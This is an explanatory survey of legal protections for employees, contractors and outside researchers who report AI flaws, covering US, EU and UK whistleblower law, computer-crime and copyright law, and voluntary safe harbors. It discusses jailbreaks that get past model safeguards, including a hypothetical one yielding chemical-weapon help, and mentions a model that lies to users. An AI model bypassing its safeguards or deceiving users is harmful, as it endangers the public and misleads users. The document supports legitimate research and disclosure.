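Only a "covered employee" can rely on the catastrophic-risk provision. The statute defines one as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and a theft of model weights that leads to injury or property loss. LawAI explains that anyone in information security arguably addresses the risk of stolen weights, so a court could find that a large share of the staff qualifies. It could also limit the definition to the few people on the safety team who handle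 catastrophic risks. Until a court decides, employees near the boundary can't be sure whether the provision covers them.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. SB 53 covers only employees, whereas SB 1047, the AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would also have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the most serious risks. LawAI notes that developers often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws). A contractor who has worked full-time for one developer for years might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but an evaluator with several clients probably could not.

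The narrow scope should make reports better informed, because people who handle these risks for a living are well placed to judge them. But it may also exclude the person who notices the flaw, such as an engineer in another department who sees it in the logs.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects any employee, whatever their job, who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency. SB 53 gives employees more violations to report by placing new duties on frontier developers. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also follow their published safety frameworks, so section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports that the developer skipped a test its framework requires.

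#### How SB 53 works in practice

Covered employees do not have to tell the developer first. According to FindLaw's text of the statute, they can report directly to the state attorney general or a federal authority, or to a manager or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate the problem. The list does not include journalists, other developers or foreign regulators. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests.

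Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses. An employee can use the channel in good faith, but LawAI points out that protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is harder to show. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under this part of the law if the developer punished her.

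The burden of proof often decides retaliation cases, because employers rarely admit the reason for a dismissal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and that uncertainty favours the employer where the employee carries the whole burden of proof.

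SB 53 shifts much of the burden of proof to the developer. The employee must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even if she had not made the report.

A court can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. Employees who win can recover damages and legal fees. The state's own penalty for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. That amount is negligible for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue, so the deterrent is mostly the employee's own lawsuit.

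LawAI also doubts how much it would achieve to report a danger that breaks no law. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

### The rest of US law

No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a patchwork of state laws, court-made doctrines and federal statutes for particular industries and subjects, such as one for railroad workers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, which helps if a developer has misled its investors about a flaw.

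People who work for government contractors come closest to having federal protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code protects them if they reasonably believe they have evidence of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and a parallel statute covers defence contractors. Several leading developers sell to the government, but a developer would probably argue that the danger has to concern its government work, and a jailbreak of a consumer chatbot might not. Congress may expand these protections, since Newsroom America reports that a Senate bill on whistleblowing by contractors was on the House floor list on 30 November 2026.

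Section 740 of New York's Labor Law is broader than California's SB 53. Since 2022, it has covered employees, former employees and individual contractors who reasonably believe that the employer's conduct breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI writes that significant harm to even one person can be enough, whereas SB 53 requires a risk to more than 50 people.

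In return for this protection, New York requires the employee to make a good-faith effort to notify her employer before she goes to a public body. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, if she reasonably expects someone to destroy evidence, or if she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows and will not act. The rule adds little burden for a finder who has already given the developer proper notice.

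### Bills before Congress

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general or any member of Congress without telling their employer first. They would need a reasonable belief that they were reporting one of three things:

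- a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology
- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

The security provision is the most generous to employees because they would not have to show that anyone broke the law or predict how much harm a theft would cause. An employee who found that a developer's model weights were poorly guarded could report it before anyone tried to steal them.

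The "substantial and specific" test comes from the law that protects federal government employees. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking. Teresa Chambers, the US Park Police chief, lost her job after warning that staff shortages endangered the public. In her case, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how serious it would be. A federal board ordered her reinstatement in 2011. Under that approach, a small chance of very serious harm might qualify, but a general fear that AI will go badly would not be specific enough.

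The bill's wording adds a further hurdle. In its *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, objects to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". An employee might need evidence of both the danger and the employer's poor response, and the employer could argue in its defense that it had responded. For example, a developer working honestly on a severe jailbreak could plausibly call its response appropriate, even if the fix will take months. AIWI is right to want the phrase removed. It also wants the bill to cover violations of state AI laws, which are developing faster than federal law.

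The bill would protect contracted testers unevenly. It defines an employer as whoever pays the individual for work, so a freelance red-teamer could bring a claim against the developer that hired them. A salaried employee of an outside evaluator could apparently bring a claim only against the evaluator, although the developer has more reason to retaliate and could do so by ending the evaluator's access.

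A person who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. Once the employee showed that her report contributed to the retaliation, the employer would need clear and convincing evidence to defend itself, as under SB 53. An employee who won would get her job back, double back pay, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

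#### What had become of the bills by December 2026

The bill had not passed by mid-October 2026, when the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for it. Its best chance was the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues report that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons filed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill in June. The Congressional Record (2026) lists a batch of amendments to that bill from 23 June, numbered slightly lower than theirs, each of which the Senate "ordered to lie on the table", the usual status of an amendment that has been filed but not taken up.

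The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a defence bill on 8 December that negotiators had built from the version the committee reported on 16 June and the one the House passed in July. The Grassley-Coons amendment came too late for the committee's version, so its wording could have entered the final text only through the House or the negotiators. The committee's announcement gives no sign that it did. Even if it did, the protections would take effect only once the bill became law, so an employee should check the enacted text before relying on them.

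The broader Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes it as a 269-page discussion draft, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June to gather comments before introducing a bill. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on the final wording, employees could gain a federal protection and lose part of SB 53.

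In July, lawmakers took part of the draft and introduced it separately as the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the act's audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. A month later, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the act in September. Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December.

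Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced a different approach in October, a bill that would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. It could help an employee whose company advertises a safeguard that does not work. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

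### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive sets minimum rules that each member state has put into its own law. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, consumer protection and data protection. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that act from 2 August 2026. Before that date, a person reporting an AI flaw had to connect it to an area the directive already covered to be protected.

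The directive covers far more people than SB 53. Article 4 protects employees, the self-employed, former staff, job applicants, volunteers, shareholders, and anyone working for a contractor or subcontractor, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI regrets that SB 53 lacks similar protection for relatives, since couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

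Article 4 also protects organisations that the reporting person owns or works for, and Article 19 counts cancelling a contract early as retaliation. If an evaluator's employee reported a breach and the developer cancelled the evaluator's contract in response, the employee and the evaluator might both have a claim. No US law discussed here gives contracted testers this much protection.

The directive protects a person only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and concerned a breach the directive covers. They do not lose protection because of a reasonable mistake. The breach need not have happened yet, provided it is very likely to. Conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules also counts as a breach, even if it obeys their wording.

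Under Article 10 of the directive, an insider may report to the employer first or go directly to an authority. Member states must encourage internal reporting where it would work and the person does not fear retaliation, but protection does not depend on reporting internally first. The same terms apply to reports made to EU bodies, including the EU AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models. National authorities must give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.

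Publication needs more. Article 15 protects someone who goes public after reporting to an authority, with or without an internal report first, if nobody took appropriate action in time. Someone can also publish immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe one of the following:

- The breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example in an emergency or where there is "a risk of irreversible damage".
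- A report to an authority would lead to retaliation, or would have little prospect of success because of particular circumstances, such as likely destruction of evidence or collusion between the authority and the company.

The irreversibility exception could give an insider a strong claim to protection for publishing a warning about a jailbreak that helps people make weapons, since such a jailbreak risks irreversible damage. The exception fits publication of the jailbreak method much less well, because publishing the method could itself cause the damage.

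According to the directive's preamble, a person's reasons for reporting are irrelevant to whether they deserve protection, so an employee who resents her manager or wants attention has the same rights as one who acts from conscience. This is sensible, because a spiteful person can still be right about a dangerous flaw. But anyone who knowingly reports false information can face penalties.

A person who alleges retaliation has to show only that they made a report and then suffered some harm at work. The court presumes that the two are connected unless the employer proves otherwise. National law must provide interim relief and full compensation.

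These rights help most when the workplace is in the EU. An engineer in San Francisco who writes to the EU AI Office about a danger that breaks no law would probably have to rely on California law if her employer dismissed her, and SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the recipients of protected disclosures.

### The United Kingdom

Since 1999, UK law has made the test for protecting workers who disclose information stricter or looser depending on whom they tell. The Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended, protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of failure, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or a danger to any individual's health or safety. A danger therefore qualifies even if nobody has broken the law and only one person is at risk.

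A worker needs only this reasonable belief to be protected when telling their employer. A worker who tells a "prescribed person", usually a regulator that the government has listed for a particular subject, must also reasonably believe that the matter falls within that body's remit and that the information is substantially true. They need not have told the employer first. The Information Commissioner, for example, is listed for data protection, but an AI flaw may not fall clearly within any listed remit.

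Protection is harder to get when a worker tells anyone else, including the press or an authority that is not prescribed for the matter. The worker must believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. The worker must also have already raised the matter with the employer or a prescribed person, or reasonably fear retaliation for doing so. If no prescribed person covers the matter, a fear that the employer would hide or destroy evidence also meets this last condition.

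For an exceptionally serious failure, the worker can skip those earlier steps. The other conditions still apply, and a tribunal will consider who received the disclosure. A confidential report to a security agency about an AI model helping with a chemical weapon should qualify for protection more easily than a post on social media.

The act covers danger that is happening or is likely to happen, and in *Kraus v Penson* an appeal tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. A one-in-fifty chance that someone will use a jailbreak to kill people would fail that test. A worker who reports the jailbreak would do better to argue that the developer is already endangering people by not fixing it, since people can be in danger without being likely to die.

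Agency workers and many individual contractors qualify for protection, but people who genuinely run their own businesses usually do not. Workers do not lose protection for disclosing in bad faith, but a tribunal can reduce their compensation by up to 25%. Compensation has no upper limit. A dismissed employee can also apply within seven days for the tribunal to keep their contract in force until the hearing.

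### The rules compared

| Law | Who it covers | Belief and harm required | Internal report first? | Recipients | Burden of proof | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | No | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues with authority to act | Employer, by clear and convincing evidence, once the employee shows the report contributed | Damages, court orders, legal fees |
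| California, section 1102.5 | All employees | Reasonable cause to believe someone broke the law; no harm threshold | No | Government agencies, managers, colleagues with authority to act | Same as SB 53 | Damages, court orders, legal fees; state penalty of up to $10,000 |
| New York, section 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Reasonable belief in lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Good-faith effort to notify, with exceptions | Supervisors, public bodies | Mostly the employee | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees, sometimes punitive damages |
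| US government contractors, section 4712 | Employees of contractors and subcontractors | Reasonable belief in certain kinds of misconduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | No | Congress, inspectors general, contract and law enforcement officials, responsible managers | Employer, by clear and convincing evidence, once the employee shows the report contributed | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, legal fees |
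| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Reasonable belief in a security lapse, a federal violation, or a poor response to a substantial and specific danger | No | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Same as section 4712 | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |
| EU directive | Almost anyone with a work connection, including contractors' staff | Reasonable grounds to believe in a breach of covered EU law; no harm threshold for telling an authority | No | Employer, national authorities, EU bodies; the public on stricter terms | Employer, once the person shows a report and a detriment | Interim relief, full compensation |
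| UK, Employment Rights Act | Employees, agency workers, many individual contractors | Reasonable belief in a listed failure, including danger to one person; stricter tests outside the company | No, for a prescribed person | Employer, lawyers, prescribed persons; others on stricter terms | Employer must explain its treatment of the worker; recent hires must prove why they were dismissed | Uncapped compensation, interim relief |

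### An employee whose concern involves no breach of law

Dana, a hypothetical engineer, maintains the software that delivers a large developer's model to customers. She comes across internal test results showing that a jailbreak gets the model to give expert-level help with a chemical weapon. The developer has followed its safety framework, made every required report and described its safeguards accurately. It has decided the remaining risk is acceptable. Dana objects in writing, and her manager replies that the decision is final. Dana wants to send the results to an authority in confidence.

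In California, the danger is serious enough to fall under SB 53, but Dana may not be a covered employee. She does not work on the safety team, so a court would have to read the definition broadly to include her. Section 1102.5 does not protect her either, because she suspects no violation. Her safest course may be to take the results to a colleague who is clearly covered and can report them to the attorney general. If Dana were a contractor, SB 53 would not protect her.

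In New York, a worker who reasonably believes that a jailbreak poses a substantial and specific danger, and who has already told her manager, has a good claim whether she is an employee or an individual contractor. New York law would also cover her if the jailbreak threatened five people instead of five thousand, but in that case even a safety team member might have no protection under California's SB 53.

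If Congress passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, it would probably cover an employee or contractor who reported a flaw to an authority without the developer's consent. But the whistleblower might have to show that the developer's decision was not an appropriate response to the flaw. A retaliation case could then become an argument over whether the developer had weighed the risk sensibly, which is the question the whistleblower wanted the authority to decide.

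In the EU, the directive would not protect Dana if she believed that nobody had breached the AI Act or defeated its purpose. But leaving open a known route to a chemical weapon may breach the act's duty to reduce systemic risks. If she has reasonable grounds to believe that it does, the directive protects her even if the authority later disagrees. She should get legal advice before she writes that the company has done nothing wrong.

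In the UK, Dana's warning to her manager already qualifies for protection if she reasonably believed people were in danger. If no prescribed person covers the subject, she could still tell a security agency, because she has raised the matter internally and the failure is arguably exceptionally serious. Her case would be much weaker if she sent the results to a newspaper.

Dana's legal protection therefore depends as much on where she works as on what she found. In California, the exact wording of her job description could decide the case, so she should talk to a lawyer before contacting an official.

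### What employees have asked of companies

Dana's situation is the one that worried the signatories of the Right to Warn letter in June 2024. They wanted AI companies to promise what the law did not require, and set out four principles:

1. Companies will not forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish it by withholding equity or other benefits that a person has already earned.
2. Companies will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
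3. Companies will support open criticism and let current and former employees raise risk-related concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Companies will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because each employee would decide when the other processes had failed. An employee who had simply lost an argument might conclude that the processes had failed. The letter partly addresses this: it says employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. The second principle is more useful for a dangerous jailbreak, since it would let employees show the evidence to experts without revealing it to attackers.

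SB 53 has since made an anonymous internal channel compulsory for large frontier developers, which covers part of the second principle. It does not require them to include an independent organisation, and it does not protect disclosures to the press.

Some companies also have their own whistleblowing policies. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy tells staff how to raise concerns, including through an anonymous hotline, and prohibits retaliation. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven developers and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Publishing a policy lets outsiders criticise its gaps and lets worried employees read it at home rather than on the company's network. But the policy is a promise by the company that might retaliate,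 and an employee may struggle to enforce it in court.

There is little evidence about whether AI employees know where to take their concerns. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* cites an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of leading AI companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, expressed worry about their employers' approach to AI, but that finding does not show whether they knew this. SB 53 now requires frontier developers to notify covered employees of their rights, either through permanent workplace notices or in writing every year. It does not require them to notify contractors, or an engineer like Dana if she falls outside the definition of a covered employee.

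## Legal risk and protection for outside researchers

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people from retaliation at work, so they rarely help a researcher who has never worked for the developer. The developer can still close the researcher's account, sue them or complain to the police, and the usual remedies for whistleblowers, reinstatement and back pay, don't address any of these.

Whistleblower protection is less certain for bounty participants and unpaid testers. A typical bounty hunter has no contract to do particular work and is paid only for a successful finding, so they are unlikely to count as an employee under California's SB 53 or as a worker under UK law. New York protects individual contractors who carry out work for an employer's business, which should include a tester hired for a project but probably not someone who submits one jailbreak through a public form. The EU directive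 offers the best argument for protection because it covers self-employed people and volunteers who learn of a breach through their work. But Article 21 of the directive doesn't excuse anyone who committed a separate crime, such as hacking, to get the information. Most outside researchers therefore need to know first whether their testing was lawful.

### The risk in testing and the risk in telling

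Outside researchers who have signed no agreements seldom break the law merely by telling an official about a flaw. If the report is wrong, the developer might sue for defamation, but many legal systems give honest reports to the authorities some protection. California, for example, generally bars defamation claims over statements made to an agency to prompt official action. It also lets defendants ask a judge to dismiss such a suit early and award them their legal fees.

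A 2008 case in Boston shows why it matters whether a legal claim concerns a researcher's testing or the disclosure of the results. Three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned a conference talk on flaws in the local transit authority's fare cards, and the authority sued under federal computer crime law. One judge temporarily blocked the talk. Ten days later, another judge let the order expire because the law appeared to prohibit sending harmful code to a computer, not giving information to an audience.

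A report can be evidence against the person who wrote it. The researcher has to describe the tests to make a finding credible, and an official may have a duty to pass on evidence of a crime. Someone who opened dozens of accounts under false names, or who reached other customers' data, should talk to a lawyer before telling a regulator about it. An anonymous report lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, since the developer may be able to match the prompts in the report to an account.

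### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US computer crime law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding their authorised access. A first offence of the simplest kind carries up to a year in prison. Companies can also sue, usually by showing that the conduct cost them at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating an intrusion can count towards that sum, so a developer that assigned several engineers to investigate could reach it quickly.

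The Supreme Court narrowed the reach of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. This broke his department's rules, but the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. Courts therefore ask whether a person was entitled to access the information, not why they accessed it. The Court left open whether a contract or policy can limit that entitlement, or whether only a technical barrier can.

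After *Van Buren*, a customer who asks a chatbot forbidden questions through an ordinary account has a good defence. The law is less clear when a jailbreak defeats a safeguard. The developer could argue that the safeguard is a closed gate, and the researcher could reply that it only filters what the model writes and doesn't guard stored information. The researcher's argument seems stronger when the model composes a dangerous recipe, and much weaker when the jailbreak extracts another customer's conversations.

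A developer's direct order to stop can make further testing unauthorised. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court in California held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. But Power Ventures had kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet addresses, and the court held that this later access was unauthorised. A researcher who receives such a letter should therefore stop testing, but can still report what they have already found.

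#### The Justice Department's policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cases against people who had only done good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and must try to avoid harming anyone. They must also use the results mainly to make the product or its users safer. A confidential report to an authority fits this last condition well. The department treats research done for extortion as bad faith, so offering to keep quiet in return for money would not qualify.

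The policy binds only federal prosecutors. State prosecutors have their own computer crime laws, and a developer can sue even if the researcher meant well. The department can also change the policy without congressional approval, and a defendant can't enforce it in court.

It also covers only security research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that people also test AI for discrimination, inaccuracy and synthetic intimate images, which may not count as security flaws. A jailbreak that defeats a safeguard arguably does count, but it is less clear whether a model that lies to its users unprompted would. After the 2024 copyright decision, the center wrote that the department was exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws.

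### Copyright law and AI safeguards

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so a researcher who breaks a program's encryption to inspect it can violate section 1201 even without distributing a copy. The copyright owner can sue for between $200 and $2,500 per act without proving a loss. Criminal penalties apply only to people who break the law wilfully and for commercial or financial gain.

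Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. One has covered good-faith security research since the 2015 round. It applies to a device that the researcher lawfully acquired, or to a computer whose owner or operator has authorised the work. It can cover someone who takes apart an AI model running on their own laptop. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so the researcher would need the developer's permission.

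In 2024 AI researchers asked for their own exemption from section 1201, which would also have covered research into bias and other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner supported the idea. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) recommends an exemption only if most of the evidence favours it, and it found the evidence for this one insufficient. It accepted that the research was valuable, but concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

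The reasoning helped researchers more than the refusal hurt them. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Copyright Office said that three common techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201:

- using prompts to get past a model's safeguards
- opening a new account after a ban
- getting around limits on how many requests a user can send in a given time

A developer that threatens to sue over one of these acts under section 1201 now has a weak case. But the Copyright Office's view is not an exemption, and it does not cover the CFAA. A researcher who opens a new account after an explicit ban may be safe under copyright law but still face liability under the CFAA, as Power Ventures did. Bypassing encryption for research unrelated to security probably also remains illegal.

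In the current round, the U.S. Copyright Office announced on 28 October 2026 that it intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew serious opposition (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The security exemption should therefore last until October 2030. The office sorted requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' evidence was due on 7 December 2026, and opponents have until 22 February 2027 to respond.

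Security researchers say they still need the protection. In a sworn filing, *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, Blaze and Bellovin (2026) state that one of them has faced litigation threats in the past three years over voting machine research. They also know of software makers that threatened journalists who reported on such research. Their examples come from ordinary software and they were asking for a renewal, so the filing can't show how often AI developers make such threats.

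### Account bans

A developer can ban a researcher without going to court. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue that this is a serious obstacle because people can use the main AI services only through accounts that the developer controls. Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen after he posted evidence that its image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films. He opened a new account, and Midjourney banned that too.

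Researchers have little legal protection against a developer banning their accounts, since a private company can usually choose its customers. A ban can also weaken a report to an authority, because the researcher can no longer repeat the test or check whether the developer has fixed the flaw. Before writing to a developer that might react badly, it is sensible to save the evidence outside the account, so that an authority or another researcher with separate access can try to reproduce the finding.

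Developers cannot tell from their logs whether someone who spends a week trying to extract instructions for a nerve agent is a researcher or a terrorist, and ignoring the attempts would be reckless. Klyman and colleagues' claim that safety testing creates no additional safety risks seems too strong when a successful test produces a working recipe. A better case for protecting researchers is that developers can suspend an account while they check who is using it, then restore it if the research is genuine.

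### Ten state AI bills

US states have passed AI laws quickly, but these laws don't protect outside researchers. Disclose.io's August 2026 review, *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, covered ten measures in seven states, including four already enacted in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten contains a safe harbor for researchers, though none creates a new offence for them or makes them liable.

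The laws and bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, and under most of them these risks include cyberattacks. Disclose.io infers that this duty will indirectly give developers another reason to refuse requests that resemble attacks, even when the user has permission to test the system in question. It also notes that developers were already refusing such requests before the bills existed. The same incentive could make developers quicker to ban people who test safeguards against weapons.

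The measures differ in which cyberattacks they cover, and this matters to researchers. Michigan's HB 4668 and Illinois's HB 3506, neither of which was law at the time of the review, refer to cyberattacks that a model conducts or assists. Taken alone, that phrase covers a security tester hired by a client as well as a criminal. California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it count only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. That excludes most human-led research, but an AI agent that scans a client's network on its own could still fit the description. All these measures also set thresholds for harm far above anything an authorised test would cause.

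Connecticut's law has the most useful definition of a cyberattack, which is access that is unauthorised or goes beyond what the owner allowed, so an authorised test is not an attack. Disclose.io recommends this wording to other states but points out that it is not a safe harbor, since it doesn't stop a developer from treating an authorised test as misuse. The definition also does little to protect a researcher who tests the developer's own model without permission.

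### What voluntary safe harbors promise

Without a statutory safe harbor, researchers have to rely on developers' promises. In July 2023, leading AI companies told the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. By March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates thought the companies had done too little. They signed an open letter asking developers to promise not to take legal action over good-faith evaluation and to adopt fairer rules on access, so that a developer could not ban researchers for criticizing it.

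The letter was a nonbinding request for the freedom to test models. It did not ask for a right to report flaws to an authority over a developer's objection. Klyman and colleagues, who helped lead the campaign, reported three months later that several companies would not change their policies until the government made them. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

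Governments could use their buying power instead of new laws. Farid Johnson, policy director at the Knight Institute, a free-speech campaign group, notes that the 34-author paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* urged governments to favour AI systems that outsiders have evaluated. A developer that wants public contracts would then have a commercial reason to let researchers in.

#### HackerOne's AI framework

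In January 2026 HackerOne introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise for its customers to adopt. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, adopters agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. They also grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of use, and support the researcher if somebody else sues over authorised work. The promise covers only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls, so if a company builds a chatbot on another developer's model, its promise may not stop that developer from suing the researcher.

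HackerOne's framework addresses several gaps in older policies. It covers attempts to bypass safeguards and provoke unintended outputs, which a promise limited to security research might not cover. Under the framework, a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, or withdraw protection afterwards because of a dispute with the researcher.

HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for traditional security research by default in new programmes, but customers have to opt in to the AI version. It names General Motors, John Deere, the UK Ministry of Defence and the US Postal Service as organisations with safe harbors, but does not identify any adopters of the AI version. Programmes that adopt the AI version display a badge, which researchers can look for before testing a developer's systems. Researchers should also check the programme's scope, because adopting the safe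 harbor does not add any systems to it.

HackerOne's safe harbor framework doesn't expressly protect researchers who report to an authority against the developer's wishes. A researcher could argue that a confidential report uses the findings to improve safety, as HackerOne's definition of good-faith security research requires, and that the developer can't withdraw its permission for the tests just because it dislikes the report. Both arguments are sensible, but the framework also refers to ethical disclosure to the organisation, and a developer might say that reporting to an authority without its consent was not ethical. Researchers who have agreed to a bounty's confidentiality terms may also still be bound by them, since the safe harbor doesn't clearly override those terms.

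#### Guidance from four governments

In July 2026, CISA and partners in three other countries issued guidance recommending that software suppliers offer researchers a safe harbor. Its sample wording has the supplier promise to consider research authorised, and not to recommend or pursue legal action, if the researcher makes "a good-faith effort to comply with this policy". The supplier also promises to make the authorisation known if a third party sues the researcher.

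The guidance also tells suppliers to avoid blanket NDAs, to consider accepting anonymous reports, and to check that outside bounty programmes don't use NDAs to prevent coordinated disclosure. It describes national agencies such as CISA as suitable intermediaries between researchers and suppliers. On this view, it is normal for a government agency to know about a flaw before it is fixed.

But the sample promise depends on the supplier's policy. If the policy forbids researchers to tell third parties without permission, as Anthropic's does, a researcher who goes to a regulator may lose the promise when they need it. The guidance would be more useful if its sample wording expressly allowed confidential reports to authorities. Its list of activities that suppliers may prohibit also fits AI badly. The list includes repeatedly accessing a system, which is a sensible limit after someone has broken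 into a server, but measuring how often a jailbreak works requires repeated attempts.

In its weekly bulletin, *Policy Pulse* (2026), Disclose.io welcomed the guidance but noted that it does not change any law. A supplier can ignore the guidance, and a prosecutor can still bring charges.

### Countries with protection in law

Some European countries protect security researchers by statute. Belgium and Portugal offer the most protection, and both require researchers to file a report with the national cybersecurity agency to qualify.

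| Country | Effect of the law | Reporting conditions | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium (law of April 2024) | Qualifying researchers do not commit the main hacking offences | Brief notice to the system's operator and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium within 24 hours of discovery, and a full report within 72 hours | No more testing than necessary; no publication without the centre's agreement |
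| Portugal (decree of December 2025) | Qualifying research is not punishable | Immediate report to the system's owner and the National Cybersecurity Centre | No profit beyond normal pay; no phishing, malware or disruption of services; the researcher deletes any data within 10 days of a fix |
| France (law of 2016) | Officials at ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, need not refer the researcher to prosecutors | Good-faith report to ANSSI alone | No immunity from prosecution or a lawsuit |
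| UK (act of 1990) | No defence for good-faith research; the government has promised a narrow one | None | The planned defence would cover few people |
| Germany (criminal code) | The 2024 draft exemption lapsed | The draft would have allowed a report to the developer, the operator or the national agency | A new government has promised reform |

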